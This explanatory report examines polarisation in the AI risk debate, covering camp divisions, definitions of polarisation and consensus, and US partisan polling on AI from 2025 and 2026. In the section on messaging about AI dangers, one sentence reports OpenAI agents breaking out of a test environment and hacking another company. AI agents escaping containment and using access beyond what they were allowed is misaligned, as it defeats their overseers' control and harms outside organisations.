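# Why public debates about AI risk polarise, and how group unanimity can hide disagreement among experts

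## What does it mean for the AI risk debate to be polarised, or for experts to agree?

People worry about different dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear hiring software that marks down women's CVs, or policing systems that send more people of colour to prison. Others fear mass unemployment, or large numbers of convincing fakes. And some fear that developers will build a system more capable than any human, lose control of it, and end humanity. Researchers call this last kind of danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The AI risk debate is the public argument over which of these fears deserve attention, money and legislation.

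The argument intensified in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some of the criticism came, unexpectedly, from other researchers who work on the harms of AI. They thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and passed over damage that the industry was already doing.

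Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and the same fight broke out again. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) list five complaints that critics made about such warnings: the risks are speculative, the warnings distract from real harms, they are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, they keep society from enjoying the benefits of AI, and they feed the hype. These complaints don't form a single position. Critics who think the warnings hold back a useful technology want nearly the opposite from a regulator to what critics who think the warnings help companies avoid the law want.

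### The three camps, and the case against them

Commentators usually sort the people in this debate into camps. The "AI safety" camp, whose best-known members include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems, worries about loss of control and extinction. Its central puzzle is the control problem, which is that nobody knows how to specify what humans want in enough detail that a very capable system would reliably do that and nothing else. The "AI ethics" camp, which includes researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, worries about current harms. It traces them to prejudice and unequal power, which software copies at scale.

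The camp that wants faster development is the most mixed of the three. Some of its members call themselves e/acc (effective accelerationists). Others are investors, or officials who fear that China will develop advanced AI first. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives an early version of this three-way division into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". The warriors talk about competition and national security. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, so they are not neutral between the camps they describe.

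In a paper first posted in 2023, Bristow and colleagues argue that the usual picture of two camps, safety against ethics, is a caricature. They list questions on which people who think about AI disagree: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can put a number on intelligence, whether open-source models will become a serious risk, and whether AI companies gain from talk of extinction. A person can answer these in almost any combination, and many combinations fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues also name groups that the two-camp picture leaves out, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and people in poorer countries. They point out that the political left and right both include people who take runaway AI seriously and people who don't.

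This evidence consists of examples, plus a few maps of opinion that people had posted on social media. Nobody surveyed a sample of researchers about where they stand, and the paper says that its authors know of no comprehensive map. The examples show that some people fit neither of the two camps, but not whether those people are a handful or the majority.

The paper also treats the camps as real, and it identifies one basic disagreement between them, about how likely it is that someone will build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. People on the safety side tend to think this will happen eventually if the technology keeps improving, while people on the ethics side tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is, where the money should go, and whether people who warn of catastrophe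 are sincere.

Sætra and Danaher call the split into two camps "arbitrary and unnecessary" because organisations deal with different kinds of risk all the time. A chemical company can plan for a spill next month and for the gradual failure of its business model, without choosing between the executives who raise these risks. They admit that this argument won't satisfy everyone. Some critics think that people who talk about existential risk have a sinister agenda, and that listing their concerns in a shared table of likelihoods and impacts would already be conceding too much.

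In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of up to five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The gap is real, though not enormous by this second measure. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields. This test is generous, since a single stray keyword is enough, but the result fits badly with the idea of two completely separate camps.

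Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to rate how papers in one field treat the other, covering nearly all of a corpus of 3,555 papers. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field, and only 32 set out to reject it. The fields seem to ignore each other more than they oppose each other. The ratings are not very reliable, though. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was at first moderate at best, and it improved after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. They also note that their corpus leaves out social media and online forums, where open conflict is more likely to appear.

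Neither study can settle whether there are two camps, because both teams began by sorting papers into two fields and so could not have found a third. Both studies also leave out people who want faster development.

### What the words mean

"Polarised" can describe several different conditions, and people who use the word often have only one in mind. To see how these conditions differ, suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and each resident can score the plan from 0 to 10.

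*Issue polarisation* means that opinions on a question move from the middle towards both extremes. For example, most residents might rate a plan 4, 5 or 6 one year and 1 or 9 the next.

*Partisan sorting* means that opinions on a question line up with party membership, whether or not they become more extreme. For example, everyone in a town might keep the same opinion of a plan while, over a few years, those who like it move into one party and those who dislike it move into the other. This is easy to mistake for issue polarisation. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a long dispute among American political scientists over which of the two has happened to voters there. Both sides use the same datasets.

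*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust of the other side, as distinct from disagreement with it. For example, two neighbours who gave the plan similar ratings, a 4 and a 6, might stop inviting each other to dinner.

*Group polarisation*, despite its name, happens within a single camp. A like-minded group discusses an issue and ends up with a more extreme version of the view it started with. For example, the cycling club mildly favours the plan before discussing it, and afterwards wants cars banned from the entire town centre.

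*Conformity* means changing what one says or believes to match a group. An undecided shopkeeper at the traders' meeting hears six colleagues speak against the plan, and when her turn comes she speaks against it too.

*Unanimity* means that every member of a group states the same view in public. The traders vote twelve to nil against the plan, with the shopkeeper raising his hand alongside the others. The vote shows the position each trader took in public, which may differ from what they privately think.

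Real populations, like the invented towns, can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 1.14 million survey respondents on common scales and measured three things in each country: how widely opinions spread, whether they form two peaks, and whether a person's views on social questions predict their views on economic ones. The last of these is related to partisan sorting. Countries' rankings on the three measures were almost independent. The correlation between spread and two-peakedness was -0.15, so countries with a wide range of opinion were no more likely than others to have two peaks. *Do Polarization Narratives Apply to Politics on the Periphery?*, an article on Atlantic Canada, treats two distinct peaks as the strict technical sense of polarisation and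 as very rare among the general public.

Polarisation in the strict sense is a change over time. A single poll can therefore show how divided people are about AI, and along which lines, but not whether they are becoming more divided.

### Ten estimates, twice

Agreement among experts also needs a careful definition. Suppose each researcher in two groups of ten estimates the chance, in per cent, that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The numbers below are invented.

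| | The ten estimates | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 | 20 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 38, 38, 39, 39, 39 | 20 | 20 | 18.6 |

Both groups have a mean and a median (the midpoint when the answers are lined up in order) of 20%. A newspaper could report either group under the headline "Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at one in five". The headline would be right for Group A, but nobody in Group B believes it. Half of them think the risk is tiny and the other half think it is well over one in three. Only the standard deviation, which measures roughly how far the answers lie from the mean, reveals this disagreement.

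The median is a worse guide than the mean here, though headlines about surveys of AI researchers tend to lead with a median. If one member of Group B moves from 38% to 2%, the mean falls to 16.4%, but the median drops from 20% to 2%. If one member instead moves from 2% to 38%, the median jumps to 38%. When a group is split almost evenly, its median depends on which side is slightly larger, and a reader who sees only a median of 2% can't tell that four people out of ten said 38% or more.

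This also happens in real data. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Israel and South Korea have nearly the same average position on social liberalism, +0.08 and +0.10 on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation of world opinion. But opinion was much more spread out within Israel, with a standard deviation of 0.78 compared with 0.30 within South Korea. The researchers warn that comparisons between countries on this scale are better treated as a ranking than as an exact measurement, so the ratio between these two figures is only approximate.

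A signed statement hides even more, because it records every signatory's view as the same yes. The Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction gives no probability, date or remedy. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% can sign it in good conscience, since even a 1% chance of extinction is horrifying, and so can one who puts it at 39%. All twenty people in the table could sign it, and both groups would then look unanimous. A list of signatures is always unanimous, because people who refuse to sign don't appear on it. The researchers at 1% and 39% could still disagree about almost every practical question, such as whether to halt training tomorrow.

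People who agree on the risk can also disagree about what to support. Two people who both put it at 20% might take opposite sides on a petition because one of them can't stand its other supporters. So "the experts agree" might mean that they hold the same estimate, accept the same sentence, or want the same thing done, and any one of these can be true without the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who want the two research fields to work together more, warn that efforts to bring them together could hide real differences in values behind a "false consensus".

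### Why study camps and consensus together?

Hostility between camps and pressure to agree within a camp may feed each other. Suppose two camps attack each other in public. Members then find it harder to say "they have a point", so fewer people say it. Each camp looks more uniform from outside than it is, so the other trusts it less and the attacks get worse. Parts of this loop have some support. Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, trace the claim that conflict with outsiders makes a group cooperate more within back more than a century. On party politics, *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports that You and Lee found partisans feel more pressure from their own side to hate the other than most of them would personally like, and that correcting this impression reduced the hostility. But cooperation isn't the same as conformity, and threat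 doesn't always produce conformity. In the experiments of *To change, but not to preserve!*, people who felt a loss of control over their lives moved towards their group's norms only when those norms called for social change, and the researchers describe even that result as preliminary. None of these studies covered people who argue about AI, so the loop is still an untested hypothesis for them. It predicts that after a public fight between camps, members should concede fewer points under their own names, while their anonymous answers stay about as varied as before. The hypothesis is wrong if they concede points in public as freely as they did before the fight.

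## How divided is the public over AI risk, and along which lines?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and the unease crosses party lines. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it helps, NDTV Profit reported. That share is too large to consist only of Democrats. The size of the partisan gap is less clear. Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 found gaps of zero to 30 points on particular risks and policies, and Republicans were more worried on a few questions.

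### The polls and their party gaps

The case that Republicans and Democrats agree about AI risk rests largely on two surveys from 2025. In April, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled a nationally representative sample and found that majorities in both parties expected AI to threaten the future of humanity, and that majorities in both wanted strict regulation (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). In June, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found the parties one point apart. They also reported that in a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, the parties differed widely over whether they trusted the United States to regulate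 AI.

More polls followed in the first half of 2026. In February, Pew asked about confidence in the government and in AI companies (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre surveyed 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Around the start of March, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters how they felt about AI in general (reported in Newsmax, *Poll*, 2026). The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible companies, appeared in May, and The Washington Times (2026) broke down its results by party. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI between 29 May and 1 June. In June, Pew repeated its question about concern and excitement (Pew Research Center, *Democrats are now more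 worried than Republicans about AI*, 2026).

The autumn polls came while slowing AI down was front-page news. Politico and the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the results down by 2024 presidential vote, not party. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled adults on 24–28 September, and Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives the results by party. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. After the election, Sacred Heart University surveyed voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey about political content made with AI, as reported in WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content*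 (2026).

The table gives the percentage of each party that took the more worried or critical view. The gap is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a negative gap means Republicans were more worried.

| Kind of question | The view | When | Dem. | Rep. | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI will threaten humanity's future | Apr 2025 | 60 | 53 | +7 | Eichen and colleagues |
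| Concern | More concerned than excited | Jun 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Concern | Negative view of AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | 56 | 33 | +23 | Newsmax |
| Concern | More concerned than excited | Jun 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 | Pew Research Center |
| Concern | AI will mean fewer jobs | Jun 2026 | 75 | 68 | +7 | Pew Research Center |
| Concern | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Sep 2026 | 17 | 17 | 0 | The Blaze |
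| Concern | High risk of human extinction | Oct 2026 | 40 | 24 | +16 | The Pulse of NH |
| Concern | Worried about AI-made political content | after Nov 2026 vote | 69 | over 75 | about −6 | WSHU |
| Pace or pause | AI is advancing too quickly | May–Jun 2026 | 71 | 66 | +5 | YouGov |
| Pace or pause | Pause AI development | Sep 2026 | 58 | 44 | +14 | The Blaze |
| Pace or pause | AI is developing too fast | Sep 2026 | 76 | 54 | +22 | Pointer |
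| Trust in regulators | Distrust the US to regulate AI | Mar 2025 | 56 | 38 | +18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Trust in regulators | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Feb 2026 | 74 | 61 | +13 | Pew Research Center |
| Trust in regulators | Government has done too little | Feb–Mar 2026 | 77 | 53 | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Trust in regulators | Government isn't doing enough | Oct 2026 | 80 | 54 | +26 | The Pulse of NH |
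| AI firms | Little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly | Feb 2026 | 65 | 53 | +12 | Pew Research Center |
| AI firms | Lower reputation score for OpenAI | May 2026 | n/a | n/a | +12 | The Washington Times |

The gaps between the parties cover largely the same range on concern about AI (about −6 to +23) as on the pace of its development (+5 to +22). Pew's 2025 figures and the AP-NORC poll, taken alone, could suggest that the parties worry equally and disagree about speed. Results are most consistent on whether the government should regulate AI more. Annenberg in late winter and the ABC pollsters in October asked this in similar words, and both found that slightly more than half of Republicans and nearly four-fifths of Democrats wanted more regulation.

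The two polls on speed are the hardest to reconcile. YouGov and AP-NORC asked almost the same question less than four months apart, but one found a party gap of 5 points and the other found 22. Chance could explain some of this difference. The method notes in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) give a design effect of 1.68, meaning that weighting the sample to match the population makes the variance of its estimates 1.68 times as large as in a simple random sample. If about 550 of Annenberg's 1,330 respondents belonged to each party, the standard error of a party gap near 50% would be √1.68 × √(0.25/550 + 0.25/550), or 3.9 points, and the 95% margin would be almost 8 points either way. The party gaps in two polls of that precision could differ by about 11 points by chance, but these differ by 17. We can't tell from these two polls whether Republicans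 became more relaxed about speed over the summer while Democrats became less so, or whether the pollsters' samples and answer options produced the difference.

The partisan divide also depends on which harm the question names. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, which was a Democratic theme long before AI chatbots became popular. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. A Fox News survey of 1,004 registered voters around the start of March 2026 found 52% extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* puts Republicans at 58% and very conservative voters at 63%, so non-Republicans must have averaged below 52%. Yet when the ABC poll asked about human extinction seven months later, Democrats were much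 more concerned than Republicans. People who follow the AI debate tend to treat loss of control and extinction as one worry, but voters may see them as separate.

Answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions a drawback of slowing down. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, with "majorities across the board", according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that in June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being first. Its question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Politico's September 2026 poll asked whether it was acceptable to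 slow down and possibly fall behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's summary that respondents were split and that Trump voters in particular put weight on keeping the lead.

### How Democrats became the more worried party

Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI is the best record of change, because Pew has asked it every year since 2021. That year, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Both parties grew more worried until 2023, when Republicans reached 59% and Democrats 46%. Over the next three years, Republicans fell to 55%, 50% and then 49%, while Democrats stayed at 46% for a year and then rose to 51% and 56%.

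The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, and the share who were equally concerned and excited went from 36% to 37%. This looks like partisan sorting, since about as many Americans worry as before but more of them are now Democrats. It isn't issue polarisation, because the middle group didn't shrink. Pew found that the change came mainly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties showed no significant change.

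The parties were also further apart in 2021, at 14 points, than in 2026, at 7, and the party that worried less in 2021 worried more in 2026. The gap had closed by 2025, so a comparison that starts that year misses the reversal.

Who holds the White House is probably part of the explanation. In 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Opinions of AI companies moved the same way. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans lacked confidence in them, and two years later the parties were 12 points apart. But concern among Republicans had already fallen from 59% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the change of president may not explain the whole shift.

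Republicans and Democrats also came to differ more in their views of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris rankings, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, first included in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point, in a year when it was quarrelling with the Trump administration. The Washington Times concludes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year.

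### Why different polls don't make a trend

Comparing polls from different years can produce a false trend when their questions are worded differently. When Pew asked the same question in 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%. But in March 2025, Pew asked about trust in "the U.S." instead, and 38% of Republicans expressed distrust. Comparing that figure with the one from February 2026 would wrongly suggest that Republican distrust rose by 23 points during Trump's first year back.

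Poll results depend on the answer options as much as on the question. At the start of March 2026, NBC found 33% of Republican voters positive about AI and 33% negative, leaving a third who were neither. About seven weeks later, Fox News polled 1,001 voters, and its article *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 53% of Republicans were favourable. The difference came from the answer options rather than a surge of enthusiasm in seven weeks. Only 3% of Fox's whole sample gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable answer, so most of the people who would have been in NBC's middle group had picked a side.

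Questions about human extinction are the worst offenders:

- In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed that AI *could eventually* pose a threat to the existence of the human race, in an AI Policy Institute poll that Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes.
- In the UMass poll of April 2025, 56% of Americans worried that AI *will* threaten the future of humanity.
- In September 2026, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.
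- In October 2026, 33% in the ABC poll saw a *high* risk of extinction.
- Earlier in 2026, only 22% told YouGov they agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed.

A careless reader could use the first and last of these questions to claim that fear of extinction collapsed in three years, and a different pair to claim that it rose. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could truthfully have said yes to the first question and no to the last. The party gap also depends on the wording. Politico found no gap in the share answering "almost certainly", but 72% of the left and 61% of the right saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points.

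Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the survey literature and listed the shortage of high-quality tracking studies among its main gaps. Pew's series is useful because it is one of the few such studies.

### Is AI unusually unpolarised?

Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas, and the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation. There, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, from 22% of each party, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

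A 65-point gap is enormous, but the question names two politicians, so much of the gap reflects how people feel about them. In the same survey, the gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points. Annenberg's comparison therefore supports only the modest claim that party loyalty affects views on AI a little less than views on immigration. Showing that opinions about AI itself are unusually unpolarised would require asking the same people matching policy questions about AI and other issues.

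Eichen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation, although they found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured strict rules. They add that party had no significant effect once they adjusted for race, education, gender, age and ideology. But ideology and party overlap so heavily in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of any party effect, and the later shift in Pew's surveys came from the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans.

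Polls asking which party people trust on AI give better evidence for the unpolarised view. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. In October the ABC pollsters found 26% for the Democrats, 19% for the Republicans and 49% for neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a September New York Times/Siena poll leaned slightly towards the Republicans. Neither party has a clear advantage across these polls. But nearly everyone in Fox's April poll picked a party, 51% the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. In the AP-NORC poll, which offered "neither" as an answer, only about half of each party's supporters said their own side was better equipped to deal with AI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Many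 people don't yet see AI as a party matter, but most side with their own party when a pollster makes them choose.

### Divisions other than party

Some divisions within the parties are wider than those between them. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, against 49% of other Republicans. That 31-point gap is about approval of Trump, though, and his supporters approve of most things he does. The gap between the parties was 23 points on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, with 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposing a new one in their community.

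Women under 50 are among the groups most negative about AI. NBC found a net rating (positive minus negative) of −41 among women aged 18 to 49, −44 among voters aged 18 to 34, and +2 among men over 50.

Polls conflict on whether younger people are more worried about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those over 60, and the ABC poll also found under-30s more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. YouGov found nearly the reverse. Adults under 45 were more likely to expect a good effect on their own lives than a bad one (45% to 32%), while older people were more likely to expect a bad one (38% to 31%). The younger group was also less pessimistic about the economy. YouGov's younger group included people in their thirties, and many of its questions were about respondents' own lives, which may explain part of the conflict but probably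 not all of it.

### What the polls leave out

Polls rarely measure how strongly people feel about AI. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and found that the vast majority measured what people believe about AI, not what they feel. The exceptions suggest that pessimists feel more strongly than optimists. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. But these figures cover the whole public, so they don't show whether a 7-point gap between parties reflects mild or strong disagreement.

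Votes are only rough evidence, but they suggest that AI data centres aren't a decisive issue for many Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called the centres a major factor in their choice. Most self-identified Republicans opposed having one in their own area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

These polls don't measure affective polarisation. None of the pollsters asked whether people who want a pause dislike people who don't, or would mind having one as a neighbour. In the ABC poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but that is a judgement of a president most Democrats already disliked.

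Evidence from other countries is limited and mostly consists of national averages. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, though they warn that their review concentrates on North America and Europe. In a study of 17 countries that the accounting firm KPMG published in February 2023, 71% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary. The share who were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. These differences between countries don't show whether Labour and Conservative voters in Britain have begun to divide over AI as Democrats and Republicans have.

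## What turns a shared worry into opposed camps?

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans worried about AI hardly changed, but Republicans became less worried and Democrats more so. Political scientists and psychologists have several explanations for shifts like this one, but they have mostly tested them on subjects other than AI.

### Cues from party leaders

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands. In *Preempting polarization*, Kashner and Stalinski (2024) showed 851 Republicans videos with the pros and cons of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Some of them, chosen at random, received a party cue before the videos, learning that Republicans oppose the rule and Democrats support it. The rest received it only later. After the videos, everyone picked the side they found convincing and defended it in writing. Republicans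 who didn't yet know their party's position were 16 percentage points more likely to pick the side in favour of the rule than those who did. Among 841 Democrats, knowing that their party supported the rule raised support by 7.6 points.

Everyone watched the same videos, so the cue changed which arguments people found convincing. But the researchers chose net neutrality because few people have a view on it, and the effect may be smaller on more familiar subjects. Rasmus Skytte found in a 2025 article that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested two explanations for why the strength of cues varies so much. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people with clear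 information about a policy relied less on party cues, while urging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

Experiments that test how a named leader's endorsement affects support for an AI policy are hard to find. Toscano and Stone (2026) came close in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. As part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, they described a congressional candidate, randomly varied the candidate's party and AI policy, and asked whether the policy made people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump voters nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI, which was Trump's own policy, and those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly against them. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute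 for Family Studies, which campaigns against that policy, and they warn that people's reports of how they would vote should be treated with caution. Their experiment also measures how an AI policy affects support for a candidate, not how a leader affects support for the policy.

The same survey contains half of the missing experiment. Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers, and 44% agreed with an attack on AI by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, while 32% agreed with praise of AI by the investor Marc Andreessen. If they had also shown a second group the same statements with the names attached, the difference between the groups would have measured how much the names changed agreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), an experiment that did name parties, told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican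 candidates, then asked about a ban on powerful AI. That tests how people react to a party's misconduct, not whether they adopt its position.

Outside experiments, many Republicans haven't followed their leader on AI. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, although Trump was pushing to stop such laws. Early in 2026 Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The order was a very clear cue to Republicans, yet the reputation scores that The Washington Times reported that May showed almost no party gap for Anthropic. Without an earlier score, though, we can't tell whether Republicans liked the company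 more before the order.

### Political messages without a party

Politicians could also divide people by what they say about AI, even if nobody knows their party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy, or no speech. Among those who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

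The speeches brought people's views closer together, because people who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic speech and people who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one. The speeches also failed to mobilise people. Optimistic and balanced speeches made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and although 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties had avoided the subject for this reason, since a party seeking conflict gains little from an issue that calms people down. But their invented politician belonged to no party, so the experiment left out party affiliation, which mattered most for net neutrality, and the speeches were about jobs rather than extinction.

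Two studies tested messages about the wider dangers of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, so they didn't polarise the groups. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups turn a dial to record their second-by-second reactions to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. The sequence began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment that summer and hacked another company, and only then raised catastrophe. The focus groups were too small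 to show how the wider public would react, and the test had no comparison group.

### When AI becomes somebody's issue

People may also take sides on AI without a cue about AI itself, because it has become linked to an issue they already take sides on. For example, legislators can take up facial recognition in a privacy bill or a policing bill, and American parties have fought over policing for decades.

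For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who argues for it, and which existing policy area it falls under. Early sponsors avoided these triggers by placing their bills in quiet policy areas and bringing in academics whom both parties trusted. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping". The tactic became harder to use as lobbyists organised and as proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

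This evidence is incomplete, because about 2% of the invited legislators answered the survey and the case studies cover only bills that became law, leaving out those that died in a party fight. The direction of change is also in dispute. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared local officials' answers to the same questions in 2022 and 2023. It found signs that the party gap was shrinking, with a majority of Republican officials in favour of regulation by the second year. Both findings could be right, since it is easier for an official to agree that government should regulate AI than to support a particular bill with fines that a company opposes.

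Ordinary voters' beliefs about AI also matched their existing party preferences in a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The researchers sorted people into four types by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and product quality. Those who saw AI as a threat wanted laws to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers. Dolan adds that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views, but a single survey can't show that. Union supporters, for example, might dislike both automation and the Republican party without following any leader.

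*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment on this question, ran from August to November 2026, according to its registration, but its results have not been reported. It randomly assigned people to reflect on one of their identities, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If identity drives views on AI, how people divided the money should depend on which identity they had reflected on.

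### Group polarisation

The camps among people who work on AI more likely formed because like-minded people talk mostly to each other than because of politicians, since few AI researchers got their views on extinction from politicians.

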